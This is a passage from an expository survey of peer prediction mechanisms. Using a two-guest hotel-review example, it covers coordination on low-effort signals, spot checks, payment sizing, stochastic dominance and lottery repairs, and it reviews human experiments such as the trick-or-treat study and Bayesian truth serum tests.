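Alice and Bob can coordinate without discussing each hotel if they both base their reports on something they can see. Kong gives the example of people who answer with the first letter of the question without reading the rest. Suppose the guests call a hotel "good" if its name begins with A to M and "bad" otherwise, and that half the names fall in each group. Their reports vary from hotel to hotel and always match. Each guest earns 0.50 per hotel for agreement beyond chance, compared with 0.206 for honest reports. Under the determinant payment, they earn 0.25 for four hotels, nearly six times the honest amount.

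Answering by the name is also an equilibrium. If Bob does so, Alice can predict his answer exactly from the name, and her stay adds no information.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that the theory wrongly assumes each person has only one signal per item. A student grading an essay can see its length, formatting and grammar at a glance. A restaurant reviewer can describe the decor without eating there. People can easily agree by basing their reports on these features, even though the features may reveal little about quality.

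Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme run without the prior can guarantee that honest reporting is the best-paid equilibrium when people also have a signal that takes no effort to observe. Suppose a scheme can elicit either this signal or one that takes effort. The scheme cannot distinguish reports of one from reports of the other. If both signals follow the same probabilities, they earn the same payment, and everyone prefers the one that takes no effort. Gao and colleagues state the result for groups of three or more, but the argument also works for two.

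The designer can remove the low-effort signals she thinks of by comparing hotels only within each group, as with the resorts and motels. But if she groups them by the first letter of their names, the guests could use the second. Forecasts made at booking remove more of these signals at once, because Bob already knows the hotel's name. If he expects Alice to base her answer on the name and forecasts accurately, his forecast doesn't change during the stay and she earns nothing. But the guests could still coordinate on a feature that both first see at the hotel. If the key cards come in two equally common colours, answering by colour earns ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per hotel before any payment for forecasts.

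Kong also mentions a reply by Kong and Schoenebeck, which assumes that more expert people know what less expert people believe. This seems reasonable for essays, since a grader who has read an essay also knows its length. The reply offers little help when Alice and Bob both check only the length, because no scheme can get Alice to make an effort if Bob makes none.

### What occasional checks achieve

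Most designers can check a few reports, even if they can't check them all. A teaching assistant can mark some of the essays, and a travel site can send an inspector to some of the hotels. The inspector's impression can be noisy, as long as it isn't biased and doesn't depend on the low-effort signal.

Gao and colleagues compare two ways to use such checks. Both pay a guest for agreeing with the inspector on the hotels that the inspector visits. For the other hotels, one pays a peer prediction score and the other pays a flat amount. Gao and colleagues prove that the peer scores increase the number of checks needed, even though they add information. This holds for every scheme they examine, including agreement beyond chance and the match divided by a forecast.

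Suppose the inspector's impressions are related to a guest's in the same way as another guest's are, and forming an honest opinion costs a guest 0.05 euros of effort per hotel. On inspected hotels, the designer pays guests for agreeing with the inspector more often than chance would predict. An honest guest then earns 0.206 euros on average, while a guest who answers based on the hotel's name earns nothing.

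With flat pay elsewhere, honesty is worth the effort if the share of inspected hotels, *p*, satisfies

0.206*p* ≥ 0.05,

or *p* ≥ 24%. This holds whatever the other guest does, so honesty is dominant.

If the designer pays for agreement beyond chance at the hotels she does not inspect, two honest guests each earn 0.206 − 0.05 = 0.156 after effort, and two guests who answer by the hotel's name each earn 0.50(1 − *p*). Honesty pays more only if *p*, the share of hotels she inspects, is at least 69%. The share is this high because the inspections have to outweigh what the peer scores pay guests for coordinating. She needs to inspect 56% of the hotels if she halves the peer scores and 34% if she cuts them to a tenth, and she can go as low as 24% only if she removes them.

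This comparison sets a demanding standard for the peer scores, because honesty must beat the best alternative that the guests could coordinate on. If the designer only needs honesty to be an equilibrium, paying for agreement beyond chance requires no checks here, since an honest guest with an honest partner earns 0.206 for 0.05 of effort. The result matters only if people coordinate, and experiments on whether they do have had mixed results. The share of hotels that must be checked also depends on the size of the payments, which Gao and colleagues treat as costless, like grades or points. If the designer pays ten times as much for agreeing with the inspector, the flat-pay scheme needs to check only 2.4% of hotels.

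Peer scores can also help if the designer arranges the agents in layers. Gao and colleagues describe a peer-grading proposal by de Alfaro and colleagues in which teachers check the top layer of students and each lower layer is scored against the one above. With two guests, the designer would check Bob and score Alice against him. If the designer inspects more than 24% of the hotels, Bob does best by being honest whatever Alice does, and Alice should then be honest too. Each guest must know which role they have.

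Two guests who can make a deal could still defeat this arrangement. If the designer inspects 30% of the hotels, Bob loses only 0.012 euros per hotel by answering from the name instead of honestly. Alice gains 0.344 euros if they both answer from the name, so she could cover his loss and keep most of her gain. With flat pay and checks, Bob's reports don't affect Alice's payment, so she has no reason to pay him to change them. But he could still tell her about his stay. If she submits his honest answer as her own, she expects the same payment without the effort, and the designer receives the same true observation twice.

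According to *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024), Goel and Faltings designed another combined scheme, Deep Bayesian Trust, which uses peer reports to reduce the need for checks. Gao and colleagues suggest using the reports to choose where to check. An honest pair agrees on all ten hotels only about 4% of the time, so a designer could, at little cost, send an inspector whenever a pair does so. However, colluding guests who knew this rule would deliberately disagree about one hotel to avoid inspection.

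Checks also reveal whether a guest is relabelling. An honest guest agrees with the inspector about 72% of the time and one who relabels about 28% of the time, so a few dozen inspected hotels are enough to tell them apart.

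## Setting the size of payments: effort, risk and noise

Multiplying every payment by the same positive number does not change whether honesty is the best strategy, but it affects whether the work is worth doing. Dasgupta and Ghosh model this by letting workers choose how carefully to look as well as what to report.

### Paying enough for a careful look

Suppose paying attention to a stay costs a guest 0.10 euros of effort. When Bob is attentive and honest, scoring agreement beyond chance gives Alice an average of 0.206 points per hotel if she is too, and zero if she answers without paying attention. Attention is therefore worth the effort only if each point is worth more than 0.10 / 0.206, or about 0.49 euros.

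To find the minimum payment per point under any payment rule, the designer divides the cost of effort by the difference between what honesty and the best uninformed answer earn. When matches are rewarded, Alice earns 0.722 points for honesty and 0.59 for always saying "good", so each match must pay at least 0.76 euros. The minimum also depends on the mix of hotels. If 90% of them are good, attention earns only 0.088 points under agreement beyond chance, and a point must pay 1.13 euros.

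The designer may not know what effort costs. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) studies workers with different costs who answer yes-or-no questions, and gives them a reason to report their costs truthfully. Alice and Bob can also have different pay scales. If attention costs Bob 0.30 euros, each of his points must be worth 1.46 euros, while Alice's can stay at 0.49.

*More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) points out that dominant truthfulness makes honesty the best way to report a signal, but may not give people enough reason to obtain one. The paper models low effort as noise added to the signal that full effort would have produced, and looks for the best dominantly truthful payment.

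Alice's reward also depends on Bob's effort. If he pays attention at only some hotels and guesses at the rest, her attention earns proportionally less. At 0.49 euros per point, she needs to expect him to pay attention at almost every hotel. At 1 euro, 49% of the hotels is enough, and at 2 euros, 24%. But if he never pays attention, her effort earns nothing, however much a point is worth, so there is always an equilibrium in which neither guest pays attention. *Spot Check Equivalence* finds a related problem in simulations of larger groups. When everyone makes little effort, each person's score depends on noisy reports from others, so the scores measure effort poorly.

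Higher pay doesn't help against guests who match each other's reports by basing their answers on the hotel's name, because doubling all payments also doubles what these guests gain from doing so.

### Payments below zero

With four hotels, bad luck will still give a pair of attentive, honest guests a score below zero on agreement beyond chance about 12% of the time. A base fee large enough to cover the worst possible score keeps every payment at zero or above, a restriction economists call *limited liability*.

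The fee can be much larger than the cost of the effort. The figures below are for four hotels, where attention costs 0.40 euros in total and the scale is set just high enough to cover it. The determinant payment is the version averaged over all ways to split the list.

| In euros, per guest | Agreement beyond chance | Determinant payment |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one point | 0.49 | 9.44 |
| Base fee | 1.30 | 3.15 |
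| Average total for an honest guest | 1.70 | 3.55 |
| Largest possible total | 2.59 | 9.44 |
| Standard deviation | 0.53 | 2.01 |

A guest who always says "good" keeps the whole base fee. Under the determinant payment, looking at half the hotels and guessing at the others adds only a quarter as much to the fee as looking at them all. If Alice's first three stays were all good or all bad, which happens 27% of the time, her expected score is zero whatever she does next, so she has no reason to evaluate the fourth.

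The designer may sometimes want negative payments. In *Dwelling on the Negative*, Witkowski, Bachrach and colleagues study people who rank two objects and differ in how often they get the order right. Penalties for disagreement can make taking part worthwhile only for those above a chosen level of ability. Suppose agreement pays 1 euro, disagreement costs 1 euro, and the other person is right 80% of the time. Someone who guesses earns nothing on average, while someone who is right with probability *q* earns 0.6(2*q* − 1). If looking costs 0.10 euros, only people who are right at least 58% of the time should take part. In a group this removes weak raters, but with only two people it can leave one of them without a peer.

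### How many questions

The average payment varies less when the list is longer. For yes-or-no answers, agreement beyond chance, averaged over all pairs of hotels, is exactly twice the sample covariance between the two people's reports, with "good" counted as 1 and "bad" as 0, so its variance follows from a standard formula. Aznag and colleagues derive the variance of the averaged determinant payment. The next table gives the standard deviation of both payments, each scaled so that an honest guest earns 1 euro on average for the whole list, before any base fee.

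| Number of hotels | Agreement beyond chance | Determinant payment |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.32 | 5.03 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 1.72 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 1.08 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

On long lists, the standard deviation is roughly 2.2/√*k* euros for agreement beyond chance and 4.4/√*k* euros for the determinant payment, where *k* is the number of hotels. To reduce it to a quarter of the average payment, the designer needs about 80 hotels under agreement beyond chance and about 310 under the determinant payment. The determinant payment needs four times as many because squaring a noisy quantity doubles its relative error, and halving the error takes four times as many hotels.

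Aznag and colleagues identify three exceptional joint tables for which the variance of the determinant payment falls as 1/*k*². In one of them, both people report fair coin tosses. On a long list, the determinant payments of two guests who report this way therefore settle near zero faster than honest guests' payments settle near their average.

### Guests who care about more than the average

The guarantees so far, except the one for rankings, assume that guests are *risk-neutral*, meaning that they care only about their average payment. But a site might drop any reviewer whose score falls below zero. If it scores guests on four hotels by agreement beyond chance, this rule removes 12% of honest guests but no one who always says "good", because a constant answer always scores exactly zero. A guest who mainly wants to stay on the site is therefore safer always saying "good" than making the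 effort to report honestly. The determinant payment has the same weakness, with honest guests scoring below zero 6% of the time.

A wish for large payments can also give guests a reason to lie. If the designer weights matches by frequency, a match on "good" pays 1.69 and a match on "bad" pays 2.44. Suppose she gives a prize only to guests who score at least 2 on a single hotel. Honest guests win it 27% of the time, compared with 41% for guests who always say "bad".

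*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* requires the stronger guarantee that the ranking scheme gave, which rules out both problems. A payment is *stochastically dominant truthful* if, when Bob is honest, no strategy gives Alice a better chance than honesty does of reaching any given score. Her attitude to risk then doesn't matter, as long as she prefers higher scores.

None of the three payment rules that the paper examines in detail meets this standard in general:

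- Plain matching meets it only if each guest thinks the other most likely observed what she did. Each question then scores 0 or 1, and honesty makes a 1 most likely. This holds for the hotel with the 0.7 prior but not the one with the 0.9 prior.
- The peer truth serum, which weights matches by frequency, fails because a constant rare answer can be the likeliest way to earn the top payment.
- Correlated Agreement fails because a constant answer can avoid the lowest score. In the yes-or-no case, the designer can repair it by dividing the hotels into separate pairs. She credits Alice for agreeing with Bob about the first hotel in a pair, and deducts a point if her report about that hotel agrees with his about the second.

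For honest guests in the hotel example, each pair scores 1 with probability 0.345 and −1 with probability 0.139. If Alice gives a constant answer, both probabilities are 0.242, so honesty is better whether she cares more about getting 1 or avoiding −1. With three possible answers, separate pairs are not always enough to guarantee this.

### Turning the score into a lottery

There is a repair for any truthful payment with an upper and a lower limit. The designer converts the score into a probability,

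(score − lowest possible score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score),

and awards a fixed prize with that probability. Alice either wins or doesn't, so all she can want is a better chance of winning. Her average chance rises in step with her average score, which honesty already maximises. Miller and colleagues suggested such lotteries for people who dislike risk, and the newer paper proves that they work for anyone who prefers winning.

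For example, the designer can turn the frequency-weighted payment into a lottery for each hotel. A match on "bad" always wins, a match on "good" wins with probability 1.69 / 2.44 = 0.69, and a mismatch loses. After a good stay, Alice wins with probability 0.53 if she is honest and 0.24 if she lies. After a bad stay, the probabilities are 0.66 and 0.24.

The repair adds noise. The paper measures its effect with *sensitivity*, the rate at which the average score rises as Alice gives her attention to more hotels, divided by the score's standard deviation. Using one lottery for the whole list loses the benefit of averaging, and for plain matching on *k* hotels it would divide sensitivity by √*k*. Holding a separate lottery for each hotel, or for each separate pair, and averaging the results recovers much of the loss.

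The paper also proposes *enforced agreement* for yes-or-no questions. The designer fixes in advance how many of Alice's reports will count as "good". If the quota is 12 out of 20 and Alice says "good" 15 times, the designer changes three of those reports, picked at random, to "bad", and then pays Alice for matches with Bob. Over-reporting the common answer no longer helps Alice, and honesty is stochastically dominant for any quota if her signals and Bob's are positively correlated. If Bob always says "good", Alice gets exactly 12 matches whatever she does, fewer than the 13.7 that honest guests average.

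Applied to 20 hotels at the 0.7 prior, with an attentive Alice and Bob, the definitions give these figures:

| Payment | Stochastically dominant here? | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain matching | yes | 2.05 |
| Match weighted by frequency | no | 2.03 |
| The same, with a lottery for each hotel | yes | 1.58 |
| The same, with one lottery for the list | yes | 0.35 |
| Agreement beyond chance, using all pairs | no | 1.96 |
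| The same, using ten separate pairs | yes | 0.98 |
| The same, with a lottery for each separate pair | yes | 0.67 |
| Enforced agreement, with a quota of 12 | yes | 1.62 |
| Determinant payment | no | 1.84 |

The determinant payment does better here than you would expect from its spread, because it also changes more when attention lapses slightly. With a list of four hotels, however, it is about half as sensitive to such a lapse as the payment for agreement beyond chance.

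In simulations based on real yes-or-no judgements of chemical compounds, enforced agreement was the most sensitive of the stochastically dominant schemes unless the two answers were almost equally common. It kept most of this advantage when the designer knew nothing about how common each answer was and set the quota at half. With three or more answers, enforced agreement is generally no longer stochastically dominant, and the paper recommends frequency-weighted matching with a lottery for each question.

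### Why a bonus can cost less

With a stochastically dominant score, the designer can pay a bonus for reaching a target. The same kind of bonus could reward lying under an ordinary truthful scheme. Suppose Alice and Bob report on 20 hotels under plain matching, attention costs Alice 2 euros in total, and she receives a bonus for at least 15 matches. If Bob is honest, she reaches the target with probability 0.50 if she is attentive and honest, and 0.11 if she always says "good". A bonus of about 5.06 euros makes attention worthwhile and costs the designer 2.55 euros on average. Paying for each match would cost 10.94 euros, and paying for agreement beyond chance with a base fee would cost 7.11 euros.

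The saving comes from paying an inattentive guest almost nothing, which happens only if the other guest is honest. If both guests always said "good", they would collect this bonus every time.

The paper tests bonuses in a simulation with 50 people, each answering 50 of 500 questions. Additional effort becomes harder as people put in more, and anyone whose score passes a fixed threshold gets a bonus. Enforced agreement with this bonus cost less than any truthful scheme with payments proportional to the score, and the saving grew with the effort the designer wanted.

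Payments can also depend on rank. Zhang and Schoenebeck's *High-Effort Crowds* separates the score that measures effort from the function that turns it into money, and uses tournaments to avoid negative payments. But under agreement beyond chance or the determinant payment, Alice and Bob always receive the same score, so a tournament between them ends in a tie. In larger groups, stochastic dominance doesn't ensure that truthful reporting is the best strategy in a tournament, because a lie that lowers someone's own score may still improve her chance of beating the others.

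### Which guest was careless?

A low joint score doesn't show who was responsible. Suppose Alice pays attention at half the hotels and otherwise guesses "good" 59% of the time, while Bob is fully attentive. Their average score falls from 0.206 to 0.103, and their reports follow this table:

| | Bob: "good" | Bob: "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: "good"** | 0.400 | 0.190 |
| **Alice: "bad"** | 0.190 | 0.220 |

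If Bob were the careless one, the table would be exactly the same, so we could not tell from their reports alone which agent was careless, however many reports we had.

Reports from a third guest, Carol, can show how attentive Alice was relative to Bob. If Carol is as attentive as Bob, her agreement beyond chance averages 0.206 with Bob and 0.103 with Alice. The ratio shows that Alice was half as attentive as Bob, provided all three would judge hotels alike if they paid attention. An inspector who visits some of the hotels can take Carol's place. Kong's rule for evaluating people's information also needs three people.

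Even with a way to separate the two guests, a single list is a noisy measure. Suppose one pair is fully attentive and in another Alice is attentive at only half the hotels. The less attentive pair will score higher about 25% of the time on lists of 20 hotels and about 6% of the time on lists of 100.

### Payments as a measure of quality

Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) argue in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* that schemes should be fair in their actual payments as well as on average. For example, a student who deserves a B has reason to complain about a lottery between an A and an F. They define *measurement integrity* as how well the payments people actually receive reflect the quality of their reports.

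Burrell and Schoenebeck tested this by simulating classes of 500 students, each grading four classmates' submissions per assignment on a scale from 0 to 10. The simulated students differed in effort and in how generously they graded, and all reported honestly. The researchers ran 50 semesters for each number of assignments from 1 to 15, and compared students' total payments with how far the grades they gave were from the true ones. They then repeated the comparison with nearly 11,000 peer grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University.

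A simple baseline that paid students for giving grades close to a submission's average grade did very well. In the longer simulated semesters, its payments had an almost perfect linear relationship with accuracy. Most peer prediction schemes, including a version of Correlated Agreement, did worse than plain matching. The two main exceptions used a statistical model of how generous and reliable each grader was. The real grades were noisier, but the same five methods did best on average: the baseline, a version of it with the statistical model, plain matching and the two exceptions.

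The evidence from the real course is weaker than the match suggests. Burrell and Schoenebeck treated students' final grades as the true ones, but an algorithm had set some of those grades using the peer grades. This may have favoured payments for staying close to the average.

The best measures were also the easiest to exploit. In simulated classes of 100, Burrell and Schoenebeck switched one honest student at a time to a dishonest strategy and recorded the change in her rank. Under the baseline, students gained by moving each grade they reported halfway towards the expected class average. Under one of the two schemes with a statistical model, students gained essentially nothing on average from any strategy tried, whatever share of the class was already dishonest.

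Burrell and Schoenebeck left the determinant payment out of their main comparison because, without major changes, it would have paid every student zero. With 11 possible grades, it needs at least 22 shared submissions, and these students graded four at a time. The successful baseline doesn't work for a pair either. When only Alice and Bob grade a submission, their average is halfway between their grades, so both are always equally far from it.

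## How people have responded when paid this way

Until now, Alice and Bob have worked out their best replies or learned them by a fixed rule. Real people may ignore the payment, or it may lead them to give answers the designer doesn't want. An experiment can measure whether people understand how their reports affect their pay, whether the payment makes them more honest, or whether it makes the data more accurate. Many studies measure one of these and draw conclusions about another.

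Niklas Lehmann's review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, covers more than 25 schemes and the experiments on them. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend using any of the schemes yet in science, policy or business.

### The trick-or-treat game

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, played children collecting sweets on Halloween. They visited a house where either 20% or 70% of the sweets were M&M's, with equal probability, and the rest were gummy bears. Each player secretly received one sweet and told a clown which kind it was. The instructions allowed players to claim either kind. The clown then paid them according to a table they could all see.

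Players stayed in the same group for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of what the others had claimed in earlier rounds. Each earned $1 for taking part plus their average payment per round.

In one version, three people played, and each player's pay depended on the claim of one other player, picked at random:

| | Other player says M&M's | Other player says gummy bears |
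|---|---|---|
| **Player says M&M's** | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| **Player says gummy bears** | $0.30 | $1.20 |

Honesty is a strict equilibrium under this table. If the others are honest, a player with a gummy bear expects to earn $0.90 by reporting it truthfully and $0.57 by lying, and a player with an M&M expects $0.92 and $0.67. But honest players average $0.91 per round, while players who all claim M&M's every time earn $1.50.

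Gao and colleagues also tried paying $1.50 for either match and $0.10 for a mismatch, so that neither constant answer paid more than the other. Two other versions had four players and based each player's pay on the claims of all three others. One had no equilibrium in which everybody gives the same answer, and the other cut the pay for such an equilibrium to $0.15.

| Payment | Players | Pay depends on | Games ending in an uninformative pure equilibrium | Games ending in honesty |
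|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on M&M's pays most | 3 | one other player | about 46%, all on M&M's | 5% |
| Both matches pay the same | 3 | one other player | 36%, all on gummy bears | under 4% |
| No equilibrium with identical claims | 4 | all three others | under 5% | none |
| Identical claims pay $0.15 | 4 | all three others | under 2% | none |

A separate group played alone for a flat $0.90 per round, and two-thirds of them told the truth in every round. Only 15% to 20% of players did so in the version that favoured M&M's and in the two four-player versions.

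Players still coordinated when the two matches were equally valuable. Gummy bears made up 55% of the sweets, and players wrote in an exit survey that they had settled on answering "gummy bear" after noticing that others were more likely to have one. Two hotel guests would have a similar cue, since 59% of stays are good.

The four-player tables prevented most groups from settling on a constant answer, but they didn't make players honest. When the table had no equilibrium in which everyone made the same claim, more than half of the players used a strategy close to tossing a coin. Gao and colleagues suggest that these players may have been unable to decide what to do with such a complicated table. A designer with only two people couldn't use either table.

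### Was flat pay really better?

Kong and colleagues object that reporting a sweet takes almost no effort, so the experiment couldn't show the main advantage of peer payments, which is that they reward people for looking carefully. They also object that the players saw only the payments and weren't told that honesty was an equilibrium. Someone running a real survey would have good reason to tell them.

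The point about effort is the stronger of the two, and Gao and colleagues make it themselves. They suggest that people on flat pay told the truth because that was easiest. If it had taken ten minutes to find out which sweet they had been given, many might have guessed.

It is less clear that telling players about the honest equilibrium would have helped. With the table that favoured M&M's, players could truthfully have been told that honesty pays best *if the others are honest*. But always claiming M&M's also pays best if the others do so, and that equilibrium pays $0.59 more per round. An announcement might still have made honesty the obvious choice for players who couldn't talk to each other.

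The comparison is also weak because people on flat pay played alone and never saw anyone else's claims, so the two conditions differed in more than how people were paid. Players in the fixed groups also stayed together for many rounds, which gave them time to find a profitable pattern. Gao and colleagues propose a new test in which players change partners every round.

A later experiment made information costly. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2024), in *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information*, let people answer a yes-or-no question by buying or selling an asset whose value depends on how many others answer "yes", rather than on a single peer's answer.

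According to Lehmann's review, participants had to say which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the "true" one. They could answer at once, or first do an extra unpaid task to draw a marble from the true box. People who bet on the correct answer did the most extra tasks, those who bet on their peers did fewer, and those on flat pay did the fewest. Doing more tasks also made answers more accurate. The researchers explained the payments in full and didn't hint that honesty was best.

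These results are consistent with those from the trick-or-treat game. A peer payment gives people who already have the information a reason to look for a report that pays more than the truth, while flat pay gives people no reason to work for information they don't yet have.

### Whether people understand the payment

The trick-or-treat players seem to have understood their incentives well and misreported to earn more. Of the workers who tried the quiz on the rules, 79% passed. Players facing the table that favoured M&M's earned $1.13 per round, more than the $0.91 they would have averaged by being honest.

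In most tests of the Bayesian truth serum, researchers don't explain how the payment works. They tell participants that an algorithm can measure how truthful they are and that the highest scores will earn a bonus. Lehmann calls this the *intimidation method*. It tests the effect of the message rather than the scoring rule, because participants would behave the same way if researchers used another rule to pay the bonuses. The message may also be untrue, since honesty gives the highest expected score only if everyone else is honest and the theory's other assumptions hold. Lehmann warns that people who discover the message is untrue may stop trusting researchers' instructions.

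A few results show the effect of the payment rule separately from the effect of telling people about honesty. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which names and terms they recognised from lists in which a third of the items were invented. In one experiment, participants received no message about honesty but saw their scores after each answer. They claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on, which suggests they learned from the scores.

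Checks of understanding are often too easy to show whether participants understand the score. In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) asked only what share of participants would receive a bonus, which someone could answer without knowing anything about how the score works. In the group that received all bonuses at the end, 96% answered correctly, compared with 76% in the group that received some of the bonuses halfway through.

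More intuitive schemes don't always feel simpler to participants. Betting on peers reduced participants' ratings of how well they understood a survey. So did *choice-matching*, which pays people partly for how well others who gave the same answer do on a second question.

Choice-matching also relies on people believing that answers to the two questions are related. Lehmann describes a study by Zawojska and Krawczyk (2022) that asked residents of Warsaw what they would pay for solar panels and how much of a budget they would spend on reforestation. Only 54% thought that people willing to pay more for solar panels would also spend more on reforestation, and up to 25% expected them to spend less. So for many of these residents, the payment did not reward honesty even in theory.

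Lehmann mainly recommends developing simpler schemes, because these may be easier to test and apply. A payment's incentives can't influence people who don't understand it. Lehmann also criticises the pursuit of detail-free schemes, which has tended to make payments harder to explain. For two people, ease of explanation favours matching or a plain bet over the determinant payment. But the trick-or-treat game used about the simplest payment possible, and this helped players see that they could all give the same answer. A designer therefore needs a payment that is easy to understand and that gives people nothing for agreeing on an answer in advance. Among the payments for pairs, agreement beyond chance comes closest to this, because she can describe its credits and deductions in a sentence.

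### Whether people become more honest

To measure honesty, researchers need to know what people observed, or at least how often each observation should occur. In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017), Frank, Cebrian and colleagues asked 3,854 people to toss a coin five times in private and paid them 1 cent for each "heads" they reported. About half also read that researchers had developed an algorithm for "detecting truth telling" and that the top-scoring third would earn an extra 50 cents. Scores depended on everyone's answers and forecasts.

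People reported tails for 43% of tosses without the message and 47% with it. If nobody reported heads as tails, people lied about 14% of their tails without the message and 6% with it. The theory behind the truth serum can't explain this clear improvement, because one person's toss carries no information about anyone else's, so stochastic relevance fails. The more likely explanation is that people believed the message.

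The researchers then repeated the test with dice, using three groups of about 1,000 people each and paying more for higher numbers. The distance between the reported rolls and what fair dice would produce was 387 without the message, 148 with it, and 101 when people could also see the score for each answer before choosing. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Frank and colleagues also ran control groups with higher pay and found that extra money alone didn't improve honesty.

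Other studies compare what people say they would do with what they do when the choice is real. The table below covers the coin tosses and two such studies from Lehmann's review: Weaver and Prelec's donation experiment and Barrage and Lee's (2010) vote among students on funding public goods.

| | No message | Told that honesty scores best | Honest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses reported as tails | 43% | 47% | 50% |
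| Share of earnings people said they would donate | 77% | 47% | 44% |
| People who said they would vote for a donation | 81% | 66% | 40% |

The message moved answers towards the truth in these studies, though by very different amounts. In the vote, the message worked only for women and inexperienced participants, and warning people about the bias beforehand worked equally well. Another study in the review, by Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022), found no difference between the message and flat pay when people answered questions about their health, well-being and knowledge of languages.

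Lehmann concluded from this evidence that the intimidation method works, but Neville and Williams later found evidence against it. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and asked 877 people how far they agreed with ten uncomfortable statements, such as that some groups of people are inferior to others. Participants in two of the three groups read the message and could win a bonus by scoring in the top half of their group. The researchers expected these participants to admit to more agreement, but the two groups averaged 23.1 and 22.9 on a scale from 10 to 50, while people on regular pay averaged 25.0. Paying one group part of its bonus halfway through, to build trust, made no significant difference.

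The message may not have made these people less honest. Neville and Williams assumed that more agreement meant more truth, but they had no way to check what anyone believed. They acknowledge that they may have misjudged which answers people find embarrassing. A young sample might see nothing wrong in saying that younger people are more productive at work. The groups differed clearly on only four of the ten statements. On three, the message moved answers towards the more acceptable view, and on the fourth it had the intended effect.

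In a study by John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), psychologists admitted to slightly more questionable research practices when they read that the Bayesian truth serum would reward truthful answers. The researchers had no record of what the psychologists had actually done, so they could not check whether the extra admissions were true.

Many of these studies also paid a fixed bonus to the top third or half of participants. As the last section explained, a scheme that rewards honesty on average may not do so in a tournament. Lehmann notes that this is mostly a theoretical concern in these experiments, because participants rarely knew how the scores worked.

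### Whether the data become more accurate

Lehmann remarks at least six times that a study's participants did barely better than guessing. In those cases, even a perfect incentive for honesty couldn't have produced useful answers, because the honest answers would still often have been wrong.

The best evidence on accuracy concerns the peer truth serum, which pays more for matching on rarer answers. Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016), in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, used a version of it for peer grading in a real class. Timko and colleagues (2023) used it to collect online workers' reports about themselves. According to Lehmann, both teams explained its basic features to participants and found small but statistically significant improvements in data quality. An earlier experiment by Faltings and colleagues (2014), with online workers doing a counting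 task, also had favourable results. In these applications, a person's payment depended on a larger pool of reports, not only on one partner's.

Forecasting is a promising use of peer prediction because the outcome may be decades away. In a study by Karger and colleagues (2021), also covered in Lehmann's review, 1,284 people worked on ten forecasting tasks. Those paid for how well they predicted the forecasts of a group of proven experts were significantly more accurate than those on flat pay, and about as accurate as those paid based on the real outcomes. But the participants may have treated the experts' forecasts as a good substitute for the truth. Two ordinary people predicting each other wouldn't have that reason to be accurate.

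Two other studies had long-term forecasting as their subject, and Lehmann finds serious faults in both:

- Mandal and colleagues (2020) combined a version of Correlated Agreement with payments for accuracy. They compared participants' forecasts with averages from an earlier tournament, so participants weren't predicting one another. In every group, the average error was worse than that of random guessing.
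- Zhou and colleagues (2019) used the Bayesian truth serum to score experts on future energy prices. For Australian oil prices, forecasting a rise of 11% to 25% earned a high score, and so did forecasting a rise of 51% or more. A forecast between these ranges earned a negative score, which makes no sense if the score tracks accuracy.

In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) found that peer prediction on a public polling platform could perform about as well as *prediction markets*, in which people trade on future outcomes.

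Some studies apply payment schemes to existing human data, so they don't test how people respond to the payments. Shnayder and Parkes, in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, calculated what different schemes would have paid for three million peer assessments from online courses. In 2026, Chen and colleagues did the same for their ranking scheme, using people's rankings of ten types of sushi. They treated these rankings as truthful and found that they generally earned more than random rankings or other departures from them. The measurement-integrity study in the last section also used existing grades.

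Such calculations can show how much payments vary and whether real opinions are correlated enough for a scheme to work, but not whether the payment would have changed what people reported. Lehmann makes this objection to similar tests on old forecasts and adds that if we knew the reports were already truthful, we wouldn't need the scheme.

### How little is known about pairs

None of these experiments paid exactly two people by comparing their reports. The ESP game, described in an earlier section, used pairs and produced good image labels. But its players earned points instead of money and got a new random partner for each image, and there was no comparison group on flat pay.

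The three-player versions of the trick-or-treat game come closest to the schemes for pairs, since each payment depended on one other person's claim. Three strangers who couldn't talk often ended up giving the same answer every time, and a fixed pair may do so more easily because it has one fewer person to coordinate. Feng and colleagues' theory of learning agents gives more reason for hope, but it concerns a payment that deducts for chance matches, and the trick-or-treat game made no such deduction.

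Karger and colleagues tried a similar arrangement with two teams of experienced forecasters instead of two individuals. Each team predicted the other's median estimate of how policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The two teams' estimates were fairly similar, but this doesn't show that either team was right, because nobody could observe what would have happened under the policies that governments didn't choose.

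The evidence gives some reason, in a two-person design, to withhold each person's reports and payments from the other until the whole list is finished. The trick-or-treat players saw past claims after every round, so they could adjust to one another. Without that feedback, two people who haven't made an agreement beforehand have much less to coordinate on.

She could also run the missing experiment on a small scale. She would recruit many pairs of people and give each person something to observe that takes some effort to see, secretly recording what it shows. She would then explain the payment in full and randomly assign pairs to flat pay or to the scheme she wants to use, with the same feedback in both groups. Because she would know what everyone could have seen, she could check separately who looked, who told the truth and whose answers were right.

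## Scoring data sets and language models without an answer key

Hospitals' labels, company records and language models' answers can replace Alice's and Bob's reports without changing the formulas. But the designer has to recheck the assumptions, especially that the two reporters share nothing except what they observed.

### Two hospitals that sell labels

In 2019, Kong and colleagues designed a trade in which a medical company buys labels for images whose true diagnosis nobody knows. Two hospitals label the same images, and the company pays each for agreement beyond chance.

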